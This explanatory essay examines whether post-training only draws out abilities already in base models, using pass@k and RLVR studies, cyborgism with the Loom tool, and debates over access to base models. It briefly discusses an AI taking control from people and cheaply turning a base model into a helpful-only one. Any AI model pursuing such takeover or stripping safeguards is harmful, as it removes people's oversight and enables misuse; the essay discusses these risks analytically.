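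The hypothesis combines a claim about style with a claim about knowledge and ability, and the claim about style has better support. In 2023, Lin and colleagues compared models before and after alignment and found that it changed few token choices. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises these changes as falling mostly on stylistic tokens. Lin and colleagues also got base models to follow instructions with a carefully written prompt and no further training. But counting changed tokens is a poor way to measure ability, because one different token in a worked solution can determine whether the answer is right.

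Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, test the claim about ability more directly. They look for the shortest program $P$ that reaches a score of $\delta$ on a task $T$ when it can use the model's weights $\theta$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

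The program may contain a prompt, training examples or extra weights, all of which count towards its length in bits. If a very short program is enough for a high score, most of what the task requires must already be in the base model's weights.

Some of the programs were very short. Without a program, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. Following precise instructions took a larger program, a little over a megabyte, but that is still tiny compared with the terabytes of pretraining text.

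Critics had objected that performance keeps improving as fine-tuning data grows, which shouldn't happen if the base model already has the ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that the hypothesis requires only that short programs reach a good score, not the best possible one. That is a fair reply, but it makes the hypothesis much easier to satisfy. Their definition doesn't specify how short or how good a program has to be, and it doesn't count the training needed to find the program.

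Their own results also suggest that post-training may add something. The best GSM8K score they got from the pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was 58.4%, and reaching it required a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, the best score was 82.8%, and making the program longer than about a kilobyte hardly improved the score. Part of that 24-point gain probably reflects practice on similar questions, since the developers had included GSM8K's training problems in the post-training data, but a gain that large is still hard to reconcile with "almost entirely".

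Evidence from inside the network is also mixed. In *Represented but misread* (2026), researchers took the internal states a model produces when it processes a passage of text and swapped them between the base and post-trained versions. From the middle layers onward, the swap did not change the model's judgement of the text. But in some models, including Gemma 3, post-training reduced the information available at the point where the model answers. The hypothesis seems to hold for how these models represent a text, but less well for how they use that representation.

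### Many attempts at the same problem

Reasoning models are the hardest case for the view that post-training only selects, because their scores in mathematics and programming are so much higher than those of their base models. A common way to test them is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

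$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first problem 60% of the time and the second one never. On a single attempt, the base model averages 2% and the RL model 30%. With 256 attempts, the base model has about a 99% chance of solving each problem at least once, while the RL model averages 50% because it never solves the second one. The base model's average overtakes the RL model's at 35 attempts.

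Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. On mathematics benchmarks, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained by RLVR (reinforcement learning on checkable answers). The RL models solved more problems at small $k$, but the base models overtook them at large $k$ on every benchmark. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at $k=128$. They concluded that RLVR makes correct solutions easier to sample but adds no fundamentally new reasoning and narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

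With hundreds of attempts, a base model can guess the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. They checked 25 problems for each model and found at least one sound argument for 24 of the base model's and 23 of the RL model's. On AIME 2024, a much harder competition for high-school students, they had only a handful of such problems to check. The starting models also had an advantage in programming, where guessing is almost impossible because a solution must pass a set of tests. But those models had already had other post-training, so that result compares two post-trained models.

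### Borrowing tokens from the RL model

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* examines which token choices produce the gain from RL. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RLVR, without any SFT, and tested it on 120 AIME problems. Its single-attempt score rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions while the RL model ran alongside it, and used the RL model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These replacements occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

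| How the solution is written | Solved on one attempt | Share of the RL gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, using its own top token where the models differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| Base model, borrowing the RL model's token where they differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| RL model alone | 19.3% | 100% |

The RL model nearly always opened with "Alright, I have this problem", and forcing the base model to start with just "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain. The word probably helps by leading the model into a kind of text in which someone works through a problem carefully, rather than by teaching it any mathematics.

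The rest of the gain is harder to explain as selection. Four per cent of a typical response of about 6,200 tokens is roughly 250 borrowed tokens, each of which affects everything the base model writes afterwards. When the base model used its own most likely token at the points of disagreement, it did much worse. Zhang and colleagues also tried making the base model's likely solutions much more likely, which helped a little on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on AIME. RL had therefore taught the model which choices to make at those points.

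The base model still contributed variety that the RL model had lost. With 256 attempts, the mixed method solved 67.5% of the problems, and the RL model solved 61.4%. Across 16 attempts at a problem, the base model typically began in 15.6 different ways and the RL model in 3.2.

### Going beyond the base model

Standard RLVR has a simple reason to stay close to what the base model can do. A widely used version samples a group of solutions to each problem, scores them 1 or 0, and gives each solution an advantage, which is its score compared with the group:

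$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the solution's score, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average, $\sigma_r$ is the spread of the scores, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every solution fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, about 28% of groups of 16 contain at least one success. At a success rate of 0.01%, about one group in 600 does.

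Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this. They picked about ten problems that a model solved only after many attempts and ten that it couldn't solve in 256 attempts. The model trained briefly on a teacher's written solutions to these problems, then went through ordinary RL. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR had lowered it by 0.5 points.

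This does show that post-training can extend the set of problems a model solves in 256 attempts, but not that RL alone can, because the teacher's solutions brought in outside information. Yue and colleagues had also found that training on a stronger model's solutions could extend the range of problems a model can solve. At least three of the five "base models" in the curriculum study had already had post-training, so its average is weak evidence about raw models.

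A result with chess puzzles is clearer evidence that post-training can add new abilities. Marks and colleagues cite 2025 work by Donoway and others, in which small pretrained models fine-tuned on difficult puzzles appeared to learn the skill from scratch. They contrast this with work by Guo and others from the same year, in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text. Both results can be right, since how much a model can learn in post-training presumably depends on the task and the amount of training.

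One proposed measure of what post-training adds is how much generalisable information the model takes in as it improves. According to *Bits That Count*, drawing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to the same level, sometimes only a few bits from a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning.

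This standard and pass@k can give different results, because a model that failed a problem 256 times may have needed only a little added information to solve it. The teacher in the curriculum study supplied only about 60 solutions over three rounds. That seems very little for teaching a new mathematical ability, although the RL that followed also added information.

### What success in many attempts means

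A model that solves a problem only once in 256 attempts can solve it only in a weak sense. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, given an astronomically large number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. They consider 128 or 1,024 attempts realistic, but any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. For example, a model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 23% chance of succeeding within 256 attempts and a 64% chance within 1,024.

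Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when a program can check the answer. But a user who asks for medical advice or a legal argument can't pick out the one good response in fifty. Reliability matters even more in long tasks. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 2% of the time completes the whole task about once in $10^{17}$ attempts, while a model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes it about once in 165. In practice, the second model has an ability that the first lacks, even if the first could already produce every step occasionally.

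The pass@k results show that RLVR, in these experiments, mostly raised the probability of solutions that the base model could occasionally produce. This is a narrower claim than the phrase "already able" suggests. The increase in probability may be most of what matters to anyone who needs the answer on the first attempt.

These results may also not hold for frontier models. The reasoning experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the RL was mostly on fairly small sets of mathematics problems. Frontier developers now reportedly use more compute for post-training than for pretraining. Marks and colleagues expect that massively scaling up post-training will give models more room to learn new behaviours, which would weaken the case that post-training only draws out existing ones. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that longer training and tasks in which a model acts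 over many turns might produce new reasoning.

Results from the small models may also overstate how much a base model learns from next-token prediction on ordinary text. Mid-training often includes worked solutions, so a base model may already have been taught some of what researchers later look for in RL. A cleaner test would give a frontier reasoning model and its own base model several hundred attempts at the same problems, and check the reasoning as well as the answers. No developer appears to have published such a test.

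## Working with base models and keeping access to them

A model that gives one good answer in fifty attempts is still useful to someone who will read all fifty and can recognise the good one. Some researchers use base models this way, generating many continuations of a text, keeping one and continuing from there. In *Cyborgism* (2023), Nicholas Kees and janus propose this method for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The method works best with a base model. OpenAI once sold access to several but has withdrawn them.

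### Why cyborgists prefer base models

OpenAI had recently published a plan to hand more and more alignment work to AI research assistants. Kees and janus thought this plan was dangerous. Base models are bad at pursuing a goal, staying coherent over a long text, staying grounded in the real situation and behaving predictably. An autonomous assistant has to be good at all of these, but so does an AI that could take control away from people, so fixing these weaknesses also helps to build such an AI. Kees and janus also expected the period when assistants were both useful and safe to be short, because assistants would do little until the weaknesses were fixed and might be dangerous soon afterwards.

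Their alternative is to leave the model's weaknesses alone and have a person supply what is missing. They use "cyborg" to mean a person and a model thinking together, guided only by the person's preferences. Unpredictable output then becomes an advantage, because someone who throws most of it away cares only about the best answers, while a company selling a chatbot worries about the worst. A base model also starts over on a problem with each new prompt, and will reason from an absurd premise without objecting. Post-training tends to make a model's answers more alike, and Kees and janus add that it filters everything through the assistant's own preferences.

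Part of this argument is out of date. In 2023 it was fair to describe AI agents as poor substitutes for people outside very narrow tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* introduced GPT-6 Astra as a model that carries complex tasks from first request to finished result. This makes it much harder to argue that a base model is the more useful research partner, though it doesn't settle whether such agents are safe.

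### A session with Loom

janus built a program called Loom for this kind of work. It stores text as a tree, in which each node holds a passage and the nodes below it hold alternative continuations.

Suppose a researcher wants a base model to produce objections to a plan for training models with human feedback. Asking directly may not work, so the researcher types the plan out as a forum post, adds the heading "Comments" and an invented commenter's name, and generates eight continuations. Three praise the post, two move to an unrelated quarrel, and two make a familiar objection. The eighth starts with an interesting point about how raters behave when they are tired at the end of a shift, then turns into nonsense.

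The researcher opens the eighth branch, deletes the nonsense, types "This matters because" and generates eight more branches. If none is good, the researcher can try again or return to an earlier node, and the abandoned branches stay in the tree. A command in socketteer's *loom*, the public version of the program, also lets the researcher replace a single token with another to which the model gave a high probability.

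Choosing one continuation out of eight supplies at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Ten rounds supply up to 30 bits, enough to pick out one path from about a billion, so a person can greatly influence a text without writing any of it. janus generates from a few to more than a hundred continuations at a time, and usually branches again within a paragraph. janus's largest tree has about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch has about 300.

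Some positions in a text are poor places to branch. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) point out in *Multiversal views on language models* that a model sometimes gives one token a probability above 99%, and that forcing a different token there produces incoherent text. They suggest sampling different tokens until their combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, a position where one token has 99% normally gets one branch, and a position where the leading tokens have 50%, 30% and 15% normally gets three.

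There is little evidence that any of this improves research. Reynolds and McDonell's five test users wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages of fiction with GPT-3, and three reported a new sense of creative freedom. janus used GPT-3 to draft posts and to simulate critics of alignment ideas, but says it gave little direct help with alignment research. The main benefit was that steering GPT-3 taught janus how base models behave, and the ideas in *Simulators* came out of that experience.

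### Doubts about who is steering

Kees and janus admit that the method may not work. They also fear that it could turn into the research it was meant to avoid, because a record of someone's choices in Loom would be good training data for a program that makes those choices automatically. They compare this to improving a missile's accuracy. A better shape and better aim help up to a point, but after that the obvious improvement is a computer that steers the missile.

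They worry most that people building more powerful AI would use the same tools. They suggest keeping some of the tools private, or abandoning the project if the risk grows too large. But they expect that the harder a tool is for others to adopt, the less it will speed up alignment research.

Commenters on the essay raised the more basic objection that nobody knows how to tell whether the person is still in control. One argued that the model also steers, because it produces the options and its characters sometimes appear to pursue goals. Another said they could no longer separate their own thoughts from the generated text, and were hurt by things the characters said. janus had also found the two hard to separate, but less so when seeing many continuations at once, because each was clearly only one possibility.

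Reynolds and McDonell had already seen a milder version of the problem when their interface made it easy to generate text and hard to edit it. Users became passive and relied almost entirely on what the model wrote. janus often writes very little by hand. In one story, generated on an earlier interface, a character began to talk about a "Loom Space". janus branched the story and nudged another character to ask about it, and one of the new branches contained an operating manual for a "Loom of Time". janus had been selecting for some sort of revelation but had not planned or expected a manual.

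A rough calculation supports the critics. If a continuation is 100 tokens long and each token carries about 2 bits of uncertainty, the passage contains about 200 bits, and a person choosing among eight continuations determines at most three of them. Those three may matter most, such as whether an argument goes anywhere. But the person can only accept or reject what the model offers, and can't add an idea that appears in no branch, so it is an overstatement to say that "the human is the only one steering."

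The person also slows the work down, because someone has to read the branches. One commenter said they would be very surprised if cyborgism sped up research by even 50%, and a defender of the idea conceded that fully autonomous AI would eventually outcompete it. According to *preface to simulacra and simulators*, an introduction to a printed collection of janus's essays, janus's recent research is mostly about the personalities and welfare of chat models.

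### OpenAI withdraws its base models

janus worked mainly with davinci, the largest of the original GPT-3 models, and code-davinci-002, a later model from OpenAI's Codex line that was good at ordinary prose as well as code. In March 2023 OpenAI announced on a Monday that it would stop supporting Codex that Thursday.

Researchers objected that nobody would be able to reproduce their published results. *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, an article in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, counted 96 computer-science papers since August 2021 that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. The count is only a rough measure of use, since some of those papers may not have used Codex and others may have used it without mentioning it in the abstract. jkronand (2023), who was writing a tutorial on prompting methods for GSM8K maths problems, complained that a year of results in the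 field depended on code-davinci-002. Some replies were unsympathetic, including one that said academics should have been using open models all along.

OpenAI answered that researchers could still apply for Codex through its Researcher Access Program. AI Snake Oil argued that this was inadequate, because OpenAI decided who counted as a researcher and promised access only "for a limited period of time".

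OpenAI retired the original GPT-3 models next. In July 2023 it announced that on 4 January 2024 babbage-002 would replace ada and babbage, and davinci-002 would replace curie and davinci. It wanted to free up computing capacity, and its chat interface already accounted for 97% of GPT use on the API, the service through which developers run its models. It had no plans to release new models for the older interface, which continues a text. Requests for "davinci" would automatically go to davinci-002, so an experiment rerun after the switch could use a different model under the same name.

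In September 2025 OpenAI scheduled both replacements to shut down on 28 September 2026, along with other older models whose use was declining. It said it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose the right model. According to Microsoft's own list, the company had already set a retirement date of 27 January 2025 for the two replacements on its Azure cloud service. OpenAI recommended that customers switch to gpt-5.4-mini or gpt-5-mini, both of which are finished assistants. OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-5-mini on 11 December 2026.

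The September shutdown appears to have gone ahead. By 18 November the two models had disappeared from OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. In *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer listed the chat and text models that would remain available after the announced shutdowns, and the list contains no base model. OpenAI's changelog records no new base model between late May and early November. So the public API very probably no longer offers any.

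### GPT-4's base model

OpenAI never put GPT-4's base model on general sale. It offered the model, through an application form, to a limited group of researchers studying alignment or the risks and effects of AI. Rivera and colleagues used it in their war game. janus's household was also using it in the summer of 2023. A former resident recalls in the *preface to simulacra and simulators* that it was hard to keep the model playing a helpful assistant, and that an attempt to predict stock prices with it failed.

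OpenAI may have been more generous in practice than the form suggests. In a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalled that OpenAI gave the model out liberally and that a Slack message was enough to get access. According to this participant, most outsiders did not bother because the post-trained GPT-4 was much more useful, and the models that labs guard closely are the helpful-only ones. Another participant remembered it the same way. Both accounts are from memory, though, and a researcher who could message OpenAI on Slack already had a contact there.

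### Arguments for and against access

The need for comparison is a better argument for access to base models in particular than reproducibility. The complaint about reproducibility is strong, but it applies to every model that a company retires, including chat models. Researchers need an assistant's own base model to find out what post-training changed. Outsiders can't repeat the coin-flip comparison between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its base model without Anthropic's help. Current products also limit what outsiders can measure. GPT-6 Astra doesn't return token probabilities or accept a custom temperature, the setting that controls how much its output varies.

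People also want base models for work that assistants do badly, such as writing fiction in many voices or text that doesn't sound like a chatbot. Nous Research's essay *The Instruct Monomyth* makes a more literary case for base models, opening with the image of a labyrinth hidden beneath language. Requests for base models differ from campaigns to bring back a retired chat model, whose users usually miss that particular assistant's character.

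Demand, however, has been low. If chat accounted for 97% of use in 2023, base models shared the remaining 3% with older instruction-following models. But OpenAI had given customers little reason to choose base models. It rated davinci-002's intelligence as "Low", advised most customers to use something else and charged $2 per million tokens. GPT-6 Luna, released six days before the planned shutdown, costs $0.10 per million tokens of input and $0.50 for output. Few people would pay more for a much weaker model, so davinci-002's declining use is weak evidence about demand for a frontier base model. The recollections about GPT-4 are more relevant, and they also suggest that demand came from a small group.

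Serving a small group is expensive because a model occupies hardware even when few people use it. Loom adds to the expense, since someone who keeps one continuation in eight pays for eight tokens of output for each one kept. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, which implies that a shutdown doesn't always mean deleting the weights. Preserving the weights is much cheaper than serving the model and would keep later study possible, but researchers couldn't use the model in the meantime.

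The risk of misuse depends on the kind of access. Base models don't reliably refuse harmful requests, but they are also awkward to use. Access to the weights or to fine-tuning carries more risk. LIMA showed that a small set of examples can teach a base model to follow instructions, so a capable user could probably turn a frontier base model into a helpful-only one at little cost. Developers also have commercial secrets to protect, since raw output and exact probabilities could help competitors work out what went into the training data.

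A developer could avoid much of this by letting approved researchers generate text and see token probabilities, without giving them the weights or letting them fine-tune. OpenAI already similarly limits some models, such as GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biology, to approved organisations. Some studies would still need more, such as access to a model's internal activations.

European rules don't guarantee access to base models either. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that evaluation teams should have suitable access to the model versions with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model. A helpful-only model is a sensible choice for measuring danger because it follows instructions, which makes it easier to see what a malicious user could achieve. But a developer could satisfy this provision without giving anyone access to the base model.

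### What open models can and cannot replace

Anyone who needs a base model can still download one. After the Codex withdrawal, AI Snake Oil recommended BLOOM, an open model. Loom's instructions cover how to run a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B on a personal computer. Newer releases such as Prelude 9B come with checkpoints from more than one stage of training. A downloaded model never changes and no company can withdraw it, so new work that starts from it avoids the reproducibility problem. Researchers can also inspect its activations, whereas OpenAI's API let customers fine-tune the GPT-3 models but not see their internals.

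Open base models are less useful for studying a frontier assistant than the assistant's own base model. They are mostly much smaller, and some were trained on a good deal of instruction data and chatbot output, as the high refusal rate of one Qwen base model suggests. Developers also don't always release the base version. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, can be downloaded only in post-trained form. Most importantly, an open model is the starting point of a different assistant. Experiments on Llama can establish what post-training did to Llama, but the same methods might give different results on GPT-6 or Claude. OpenAI can evidently still test its own base models, since it published log-perplexity figures for them in November 2026.
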